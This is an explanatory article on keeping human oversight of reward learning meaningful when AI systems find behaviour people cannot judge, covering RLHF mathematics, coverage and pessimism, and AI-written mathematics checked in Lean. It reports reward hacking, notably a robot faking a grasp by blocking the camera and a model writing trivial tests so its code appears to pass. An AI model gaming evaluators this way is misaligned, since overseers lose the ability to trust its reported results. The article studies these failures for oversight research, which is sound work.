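# Human oversight of reward learning when AI systems find policies better than humans can evaluate

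## How a reward is learned from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour rather than on a goal written by a programmer. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to score well with that second model. Researchers first made this work at scale on video games and simulated robots, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one component of "post-training", the stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Post-training now also includes newer methods that reward answers a program can check.

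RLHF needs people who can tell good behaviour from bad. This is fairly easy while the system is not very capable, but it becomes much harder once the system searches well enough to find behaviour that its judges have never seen or could not assess. Human oversight of reward learning is the problem of keeping their judgements meaningful when this happens.

### Policies, trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called an *agent*. It takes an action in its current situation, which leads to a new situation. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems, a neural network computes this rule, which usually gives probabilities for actions rather than one fixed choice. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of situations and actions produced by running a policy. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the *return*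 of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy is likely to produce.

Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the only actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy is "switch on below 70." If the room is in that two-degree range for six of ten steps, the undiscounted return of that trajectory is 6. The agent starts by switching the heater on and off at random and gradually settles on actions that raise the return.

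A designer can write a thermostat's reward in one line. It is harder to write a reward for a robot scrambling an egg, because the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula can lead to *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

### The loop, and a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the reward formula with feedback from a person watching the agent. Their best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat.

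Three processes ran side by side. In the first, the robot moved about, at first randomly, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicted. In the second, software showed a person pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, taken from the robot's trajectories. The person picked the better clip, called a tie, or marked the pair as incomparable, which removed it from the data. The third process refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. To decide which pairs to show, they trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. In their tests, this crude estimate of uncertainty made performance worse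 on some tasks.

The backflip took about 900 human comparisons between pairs of clips. Each comparison gives roughly one bit of information, so people specified the whole task in under 1,000 bits and less than an hour of their time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the robot meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. At one to two seconds a clip, 900 pairs amount to between half an hour and an hour of footage, so the reward model alone scored nearly everything the robot did. The researchers also wrote a reward by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

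The backflip is good evidence that the loop can work, but the researchers supplied the comparisons themselves and, because a backflip has no official score, judged the result by watching it. Eight simulated robotics tasks that did have a programmed reward provide firmer evidence. On these tasks, training with 700 human comparisons, mostly from contractors who did not know the algorithm, worked nearly as well as training on the programmed reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback, possibly because the short clips were confusing to judge.

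### From choices to numbers

The reward model has to turn "this clip, not that one" into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the total rewards that the model currently assigns to segments A and B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

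Suppose $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, a 73% chance that the person picks A. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$; if the person picks B, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss over all comparisons as low as possible. In chess, a difference in Elo ratings likewise corresponds to a probability of winning.

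The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73%, so the formula doesn't set a level at which behaviour becomes acceptable. A choice between two bad clips shows only which is less bad. The formula also gives every segment a single number, which forces preferences into one consistent order. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) takes this restriction as a reason to model preferences as a game instead.

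The plain formula also implies that the chance of human error approaches zero when one segment is far better than the other. In practice, people make some mistakes at a constant rate however easy the comparison, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and lowers the 73% above to 71%. *RENEW* (2026) still applies the same formula to pairs of trajectory segments, though to correct an agent's learned simulation of its environment rather than to teach it a task.

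### The penalty for moving away

Once there is a learned reward, the policy trains to maximise it. In the standard setup for a language model, the situation is the user's prompt, the action is the whole reply, and one score covers the reply. Unlike the robot, which began with random movements, a language model enters this stage already competent, and careless optimisation can wreck it. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood before this stage began:

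$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the learned reward, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\ln(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over replies that $\pi$ produces, and it is zero when the two policies behave identically. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would give a reply once in a hundred tries and $\pi$ gives it every second time, the logarithm of the ratio is $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. With the penalty strength $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for that reply is about 0.39, which its learned reward has to outweigh. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to Lambert, most RLHF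 implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

However, the penalty is the same for an excellent reply and a reward hack if the reference policy assigns them the same low probability. It therefore limits how far the policy can move from familiar behaviour, even when the move would be an improvement.

(Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for one, adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons, but it starts from the same objective, and the human judgements matter just as much.)

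### Judging and doing

Most people can recognise a backflip by a one-legged robot, but few could demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues had such tasks in mind, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it.

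If that is right, people can train agents to do things they cannot do themselves. The reason is credit assignment, which means figuring out which earlier actions brought about a result. Someone who demonstrates a task must already have solved that problem, and an agent that copies the demonstration will rarely end up far better than the demonstrator. Someone who judges the agent looks only at the result, and the training algorithm works out which actions led to it.

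Leike and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. Known algorithms can take a very long time to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, but argue that judging is easier than answering if the answer has to come with an explanation.

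The analogy is suggestive but limited. Checking a round trip is mechanical, whereas a person comparing two clips relies mostly on impressions, which can be wrong. A task can also be easier to judge than to perform and still be too hard to judge. Leike and colleagues give machine code, corporate networks, folded proteins and the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem as examples of things they think unaided people cannot evaluate well enough for the method to work.

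### Three things that go by the name of reward

People often use "the reward" for three different quantities. The *true reward* is what the designers want, as it would be scored with full information and unlimited care. A *human rating* is the score or preference that a person gives with limited time, knowledge and view of what happened. The *learned reward* is the reward model's output, which predicts human ratings and which the agent maximises. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes roughly the same distinction, using separate symbols for what the person wants, the feedback the person gives and the model fitted to that feedback.

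Human ratings can miss things that affect the true reward. In the 2017 robotics experiments, the programmed rewards penalised large forces at the joints. Viewers cannot see these forces in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty before comparing. In a real application, the forces would still matter, but the ratings would not reflect them. Raters also make careless mistakes, face tasks beyond their expertise, and sometimes fall for behaviour that merely looks good. Asking them only which option they prefer also fails to record how much better it is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10, but evaluators recognise B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise see it as worthless. They will prefer A in most comparisons, though B is worth far more on average.

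A reward model has to generalise from limited human ratings. Many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, and the model may learn to rely on an accidental feature of the examples even when every label is correct. Raters also disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in language-model projects, and the usual training procedure treats the disagreement as noise.

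Both sources of error make the learned reward differ from the true reward, and the difference is hard to measure. The usual check is to train a policy on the learned reward and ask people what they think of the results. But human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so a mistake that raters make in training will probably go unnoticed in the check. The difference does not always make the policy worse. In the 2017 experiments, robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the programmed reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more credit for partial progress. Training can also fail to find the behaviour that would maximise the learned reward.

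### Where people can step in

People can rate behaviour before, during, or after training. Rating beforehand produces a fixed set of comparisons of behaviour from earlier policies or other sources. Ratings collected during training, known as *online feedback*, can cover the current policy's behaviour as it changes. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to be collected during training. In their experiments, an agent with ratings only from the start sometimes learned to keep a rally in Pong going forever without trying to score. Language-model developers often work in rounds, collecting new comparisons after a period of policy training. If the periods are too long, the policy drifts towards behaviour for which the reward model is unreliable, and if they are too short, the developers don't make full use of the labels they already have.

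The remaining opportunity is to review the *final policy*, the one that training actually produced, before anyone releases or uses it. The reviewers' verdict can stop a release, but it can change the learned reward only if training resumes.

Human judgement can be missing at any of these points for two different reasons. One is that people could judge a behaviour but haven't. For example, the robot might find a new way of landing after the last comparison, one that anyone could judge at a glance. This is a failure of *feedback coverage*, which is how well the behaviour people have rated informs the learned reward about the behaviour a policy produces. Collecting ratings of the relevant behaviour can repair it.

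The *evaluation gap* is the part of an agent's behaviour that people cannot rate reliably even when they can see it. For example, if an agent writes machine code with a subtle flaw, a rater may well misjudge it. More ratings of the same kind do not close the gap, and if the raters share a mistake, more data makes the reward model reproduce that mistake more exactly. Better tools sometimes close it. When a robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene that let evaluators judge depth.

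An agent that outperforms its judges is likely to run into both problems at once, because people often do not know how to assess behaviour they had not thought of.

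## Why the best behaviour an agent finds may be beyond human judgement

Training searches a large set of policies and moves towards the ones that score highest. People can reliably judge only some of the policies in that set, depending on their expertise, time and tools. The training objective contains a reward, and often a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but no term for whether anyone could judge the result. If people can judge the best policy, then either the designers got lucky or something about the task makes good policies easy to judge.

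(The penalty helps somewhat, because familiar behaviour is usually easier to judge. But a single changed line in a long program can be a small departure from the reference policy and still be very hard to evaluate.)

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. They take AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as evidence that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not stay inside that area. Most work on oversight tries to widen the spotlight, but they propose keeping the agent within it.

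In symbols, let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can reach, $J$ the judgeable ones among them, and $Q(\pi)$ the expected true reward of policy $\pi$. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in J} Q(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} Q(\pi),$$

because searching a smaller set can never turn up a better winner. The two sides are equal only if one of the best policies happens to lie in $J$. The inequality holds for any task, but how often there is a loss, and how large it is, depends on how quality and judgeability are related.

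### A worked example

Suppose training can reach 10,000 policies, people can judge 100 of them, and a policy's quality is unrelated to whether people can judge it. Each policy is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a 1% chance (100/10,000) that people can judge the best one.

To see what it would cost to search only the judgeable 100, suppose also that quality follows a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average policy. The expected quality of the best of $n$ independent draws is

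$$E[M_n] = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the density of the normal distribution at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one draw falls below $x$. The formula takes the chance that one particular draw lands at $x$ while the other $n-1$ fall below it, and multiplies by $n$ because any of the draws could be the highest. It gives 2.51 for $n = 100$ and 3.85 for $n = 10{,}000$, so keeping to policies humans can judge lowers the expected maximum by about 1.3 standard deviations.

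The best judgeable policy is still far better than the average one, but on average about 98 of the other 9,900 policies will beat it. Each of the 9,900 has a 1 in 101 chance of being better than all 100 judgeable policies, and 9,900/101 is about 98. This count doesn't depend on assuming a normal distribution.

A stronger search makes the problem worse, but slowly. If the agent can reach a million policies and humans can judge only the same 100, the chance that they can judge the best one falls to 0.01%, and the loss from choosing only among those 100 rises to about 2.4 standard deviations.

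The numbers are only illustrative, because real policies are not independent draws and training does not compare them all. The example is also optimistic, because its search ranks policies by their true quality. A real agent ranks them by a learned reward, which may be wrong about the policies that nobody can judge. The winning policy in the example is the best one even though people cannot judge it, but in practice they would have to take the winner's quality on trust.

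### What widens the difference

Long tasks make judging harder because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. An agent with ten options at each step has 100 possible sequences over two steps and $10^{20}$ over twenty. A fault may also come from a combination of steps rather than from any single one. Farquhar and colleagues use the term *multi-step reward hacking* for an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. A person who checks the steps one at a time may find nothing wrong.

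Long sequences also lead into unfamiliar situations, where experience is a poor guide. A warehouse manager can tell at a glance whether an ordinary shift is going well, but she can tell much less if a scheduling agent has rearranged the whole warehouse overnight.

Even when people can judge each output, there may be too many to check. Someone who needs a day to judge one output will rarely have time to judge a thousand. Mathematics has already reached this point, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. AI systems now write papers much faster than people can referee them, so verifying a paper takes more effort than writing one.

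An agent's early steps can affect how its later steps are evaluated. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Anyone who looked only at the model's own test results would have thought the code worked.

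### When the argument weakens

The 1% figure depends on quality and judgeability being unrelated, but they are often related. A well-organised program, for example, is easier to follow and also less likely to contain bugs. Suppose the 100 judgeable policies are on average 1.3 standard deviations better than the other 9,900. The best of the 100 is then about as good as the best of the 9,900, so most of the loss in quality from choosing only among judgeable policies disappears.

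In a field where people have worked for centuries, they have probably found most of the good methods that they can easily judge. A large improvement is then more likely to come from a method that they find hard to judge.

The argument also matters much less where a policy's results are easy to check, because nobody has to understand the policy to find out how good it is. Go is the standard example. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, its 37th move baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder, but after the game experts came to see it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think no human overseer could have predicted how much the move would help. An agent trained only on moves that experts approved in advance would probably never have learned to play it.

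People could trust Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning exactly. One victory proves little about one move, since the rules score whole games and a strong player can win despite a bad move. But the same rules had also scored AlphaGo's training games, so its designers had no reason to suspect that it had learned to play for something other than winning.

Without an exact reward, a baffling strategy may be a good one that people had never discovered, or a bad one that the reward scored wrongly because it was so unfamiliar. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot be relied on to notice this ambiguity, let alone resolve it.

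### Whether judgement can catch up

Experts did come to understand Move 37, which suggests that people can learn to judge more than they could before. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered the game by playing against itself without human supervision. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving them.

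This is good evidence that humans can learn some of what a superhuman agent has learned, but much weaker evidence about how much. There were only four players, all among the best in the world, and their progress is little evidence about whatever the method did not extract. Teaching them also took a research project, while an agent in training keeps producing new behaviour.

Chess has exact rules for winning, so the researchers had good reason to think AlphaZero's ideas were worth learning. If it had trained on a flawed reward, the grandmasters could have learned its mistakes from the same lessons.

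### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Reward modelling assumes that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, and this is a common reason for optimism about oversight. The assumption is plausible for many tasks when the same person does both, but oversight requires a person to evaluate what a more capable system has produced. A referee may be able to check proofs that are somewhat harder than any she could write herself, but if the system's proofs are much harder than that, she can no longer check them. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues expect that AI capabilities will eventually exceed people's ability to reliably detect failures and anticipate plans.

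Some parts of evaluation are also harder than others. Liu argues that errors are easier to confirm than to find, and cites research in which language models that could not locate a reasoning error could often correct it once told where it was. A referee can reject a proof after finding one serious error, but to accept it she has to be confident that there are none. Failing to find errors is weak evidence of that if they are well hidden.

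Liu's group built a checking tool, OSVerify, around this difference. One AI agent goes through a solution piece by piece and flags possible errors, and another decides whether each is real. The group tested the tool with a deliberately weak model, to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge. The aim was to catch as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. On 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the model could stay within that limit with a single verdict only by accepting every solution. Voting over 16 verdicts caught 38.4% of the wrong solutions, and splitting the work between the two agents caught 70.4%.

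Dividing up the evaluation made a weak judge much more useful, but nearly 30% of the wrong solutions still passed. The judges were AI models, and people may do better or worse. Stronger models miss errors too. Liu and two other mathematicians obtained an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in number theory. An early draft passed twelve independent rounds of checking by leading models before OSVerify found a mistake.

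Defenders of the claim can reply that the generator should help with the checking, for instance by explaining its answers. A formal proof is the extreme case, with enough detail for a computer to check every step. Few other tasks allow anything similar, and no program can certify a business plan or medical advice this way. So mathematics ought to be about the best case for human oversight of work that people could not have produced.

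### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results that OpenAI considered significant, in 372 families of related papers. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

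Some of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Estimates of how many vary, perhaps because people are counting different things. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the repository's own figure of roughly 42% of the top-line results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a figure of about a third of the results. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about 50% of the results were published without full verification.

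In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 families, chosen for their prominent problems, and labelled 19 of them as having a Lean proof of the main result. The table gives some examples as of 11 October.

| Claimed result | Lean proof of the main result, according to Xie |
|---|---|
| The Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate | Yes |
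| A bound of about $n^{9/4}$ on the steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices | Yes |
| A limit on how closely fractions can approximate π | Yes |
| The Mahler conjectures, about the volumes of convex shapes | Symmetric case only |
| No algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment in every direction, have full dimension in four-dimensional space | No |

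Xie relied on AI to read the manuscripts and ran none of the Lean code, so the labels describe the repository's contents and are not an independent check.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

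Liu reports a closer check of eleven preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after revision. Papers by people contain errors too, so this result is less damning than it sounds. According to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while translating a famous theorem about finite groups into formal proofs.

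Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to turn out correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total. That share could shrink fast as formalisation gets faster. In September, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours.

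A result can be correct without anyone understanding it. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's paper on it so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

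That paper has a Lean proof, so a referee who rejected it as unreadable would probably have rejected a correct theorem. This could easily have happened. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who would have thrown out another of the papers if he had received it as a journal editor.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves for people

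Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement means the same as the one in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles). The Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

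Checking statements is a much smaller job than checking proofs. *LeanReviewBench* describes a project on Brownian motion in which software picked 14 of the 227 linked items behind the main theorem for a check of their meaning.

People also make mistakes in this smaller job. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. The audits also found seven papers in which a missing assumption, usually a trivial one, made the published theorem false. Machine translations also contain mistakes. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 494 machine-translated items with their source papers and found 21 that did not match, although Lean had accepted all the proofs. None of these translations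 were OpenAI's, so its error rate may be different.

A Lean proof can also establish the right statement by a different route from the paper it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two versions of a proof about fluid motion that OpenAI announced in September. In one step, the paper takes out the fourth power of a quantity and the Lean code takes out its square. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a study that found such a mismatch, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. He thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. Even so, a mathematician who studies the paper learns an argument that the computer has not checked.

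OpenAI's later proof about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, was even further beyond its reviewers' understanding. A committee of five physicists declared themselves satisfied with it on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

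OpenAI had presented the result as including part of a million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, disputes this. It points out that the official problem description excludes "weak existence" results that lack further properties, and argues that OpenAI's result is one of these. Lean cannot settle the disagreement, because the dispute is over whether OpenAI proved the theorem that the prize asks for.

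## What a learned reward says about behaviour nobody has rated

Suppose, for now, that people can judge anything they see. A single comparison can still go the wrong way by chance, but over many repetitions people's choices would match the true reward as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. This assumption removes the evaluation gap and leaves only the problem of feedback coverage.

A reward model gives a score to any behaviour, including behaviour unlike anything people have compared. A score of 5 may be based on a thousand similar comparisons or on none, and people can't tell which from the score alone.

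### Coverage as a number

To measure coverage, researchers compare the policy whose behaviour people rated with the policy they want to know about. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define a coverage coefficient:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that produced the rated replies and $\pi$ is the policy in question. The average is over prompts $x$ and the replies $y$ that $\pi$ gives. If the two policies are identical, the coefficient is 1. If $\mu$ gives a reply once in a hundred tries and $\pi$ always gives it, the coefficient is 100. If $\mu$ never gives that reply, the coefficient is infinite.

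In *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, such quantities are called *single-policy concentrability coefficients*. "Single-policy" means that the data need to cover only one policy, usually the best one, rather than every policy that training could reach.

If the coefficient is finite, a result that Huang and colleagues build on guarantees that a suitable training method produces a policy that falls short of $\pi$ by at most a constant times $\mathrm{Cov}/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring slowly growing terms. Here $N$ is the number of comparisons. A coefficient of 100 instead of 1 therefore requires 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

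When the coefficient is infinite, the guarantee disappears. The learned reward may still be right about $\pi$, either because it generalises well or by luck. But if nothing connects the unrated behaviour to the rated behaviour, people would have given the same ratings whether the unrated behaviour was good or bad.

This problem remains even when people have rated plenty of excellent behaviour. Huang and colleagues give an example in which several options are worth almost the same. A policy that always picks the second-best option is nearly as good as one that always picks the best, but its coverage coefficient for the best policy is infinite.

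### Four actions and one unlucky comparison

The ratio above treats every reply as unrelated to every other, while a real reward model generalises from one to another through their shared features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, therefore measure coverage in terms of features. With only one situation, their coefficient for an action $a$ is

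$$\left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi(a)\right\|, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi(a_i)-\phi(b_i)\big)\big(\phi(a_i)-\phi(b_i)\big)^{\top}.$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the list of numbers that describes action $a$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two actions in the $i$-th of $n$ comparisons. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how often, and how much, the compared actions differed in each feature. The coefficient is large if $a$ has features in which the compared actions rarely differed. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal.)

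They use this in an example with four actions, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three features. The agent has to learn the weights, which are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, from comparisons.

| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward after the unlucky comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.46 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.36 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
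| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

People compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ many times, $a_2$ with $a_3$ once, and $a_4$ with nothing. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, the many comparisons between them settle the second weight at about 0.1. The first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

In that comparison $a_2$ is worse by 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the best-fitting first weight is positive and would be infinite without a limit. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and cap the length of the weight vector at 2. The first weight is then about 1.36, which gives the last column of the table. The agent picks $a_1$, whose true reward is 1 point lower than that of $a_4$.

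More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ would not help, because they provide no information about the first weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss from trusting the best fit stays above 0.1 however many such comparisons people make.

### Scoring by the worst plausible case

Their remedy is *pessimism*. Instead of taking the one reward function that fits best, the method considers all those that fit reasonably well, with a margin wide enough that the true one is very probably among them. It then scores each action by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. This amounts to a deduction for poor coverage:

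$$\text{pessimistic score}(a) = \hat r(a) - f \cdot \left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi(a)\right\|.$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the best-fitting reward and $f$ is the margin, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The coverage coefficient of $a_4$ is about 1, so its deduction shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The coefficients of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are about $\sqrt{n}$, which cancels the shrinkage, so their deductions stay large.

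If the true reward function is among the plausible ones, an action's pessimistic score can't exceed its true reward. So $a_1$ scores at most −0.9 and $a_2$ at most −1, while $a_3$ scores 0. The agent picks $a_3$ or $a_4$, and with enough comparisons it picks $a_4$.

It does so even though nobody ever compared $a_4$ with anything, because the difference between $a_4$ and $a_3$ is the same as the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which people compared many times. New behaviour can therefore have good coverage if it combines features people have already judged.

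Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated this with 100 possible replies, each described by 16 numbers. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the replies, which did not include the best one. Both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation still raised the best reply's probability. In another simulation, each reply had its own independent score, so comparisons of some replies gave no information about the others. Direct preference optimisation nevertheless raised the average probability of the replies outside the data.

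The guarantee is weaker for real reward models, which are neural networks. If the reward is not a simple weighted sum, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues includes a term that does not vanish however many comparisons people make.

Pessimism also depends on the reference against which the method measures each action, because comparisons reveal only differences. The calculation above uses $a_3$, whose features are all zero. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. In their example these belong to $a_2$, which appears in every comparison. With $a_2$ as the reference, the same unlucky comparison gives $a_3$ and $a_4$ negative scores, and the method picks one of the two bad actions. Pessimism keeps an agent close to the actions people have compared, which is safe only if some of those actions were acceptable.

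### What caution costs

Suppose we add a fifth action with the features (0, 0, 1). Its true reward is 0.9, nine times that of $a_4$, but no comparison includes an action with the third feature, so the pessimistic method selects $a_4$ instead.

An agent that acts on the best fit would do better on average than the pessimist. In 73% of cases, $a_3$ wins the single comparison, which makes the first weight strongly negative. Because the weights sum to zero, the third weight is then high, and the agent picks the fifth action and earns 0.9. In the other 27%, it picks $a_1$ and gets −0.9. Its average is about 0.4, compared with a safe 0.1 for the pessimist. Pessimism is the better choice here only if a bad outcome does much more harm than a good one does good, or if nobody can undo the bad outcome.

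Pessimism guarantees a policy about as good as the best one the ratings cover. If the best behaviour is a kind nobody has thought of, the ratings probably don't cover it, and then the guarantee doesn't bound how much better the agent could have done.

Training can also lose good behaviour without any pessimism. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a case in which the initial model is already the best available, but the comparisons hardly cover its best choice. If that choice loses a comparison by chance, standard methods train the model away from it. The probability of a substantial drop in performance is at least about 10%, however large the dataset. To prevent this, Rashidinejad and Tian gradually adjust the labels during training so that untrustworthy ones lose their influence. Combined with a form of pessimism, this method scored up to 13 points higher than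 direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. In theory, the pessimistic part is guaranteed only to compete with the best policy the data cover.

Rejecting unrated behaviour looks more reasonable when excellent behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unrated plans is excellent, and that the reward model gives a top score to all of these and to 1 in 100 of the rest. Out of 100,000 plans, the 100 excellent ones get a top score, but so do 999 others. A plan with a top score is therefore excellent only $100/1{,}099 \approx 9\%$ of the time.

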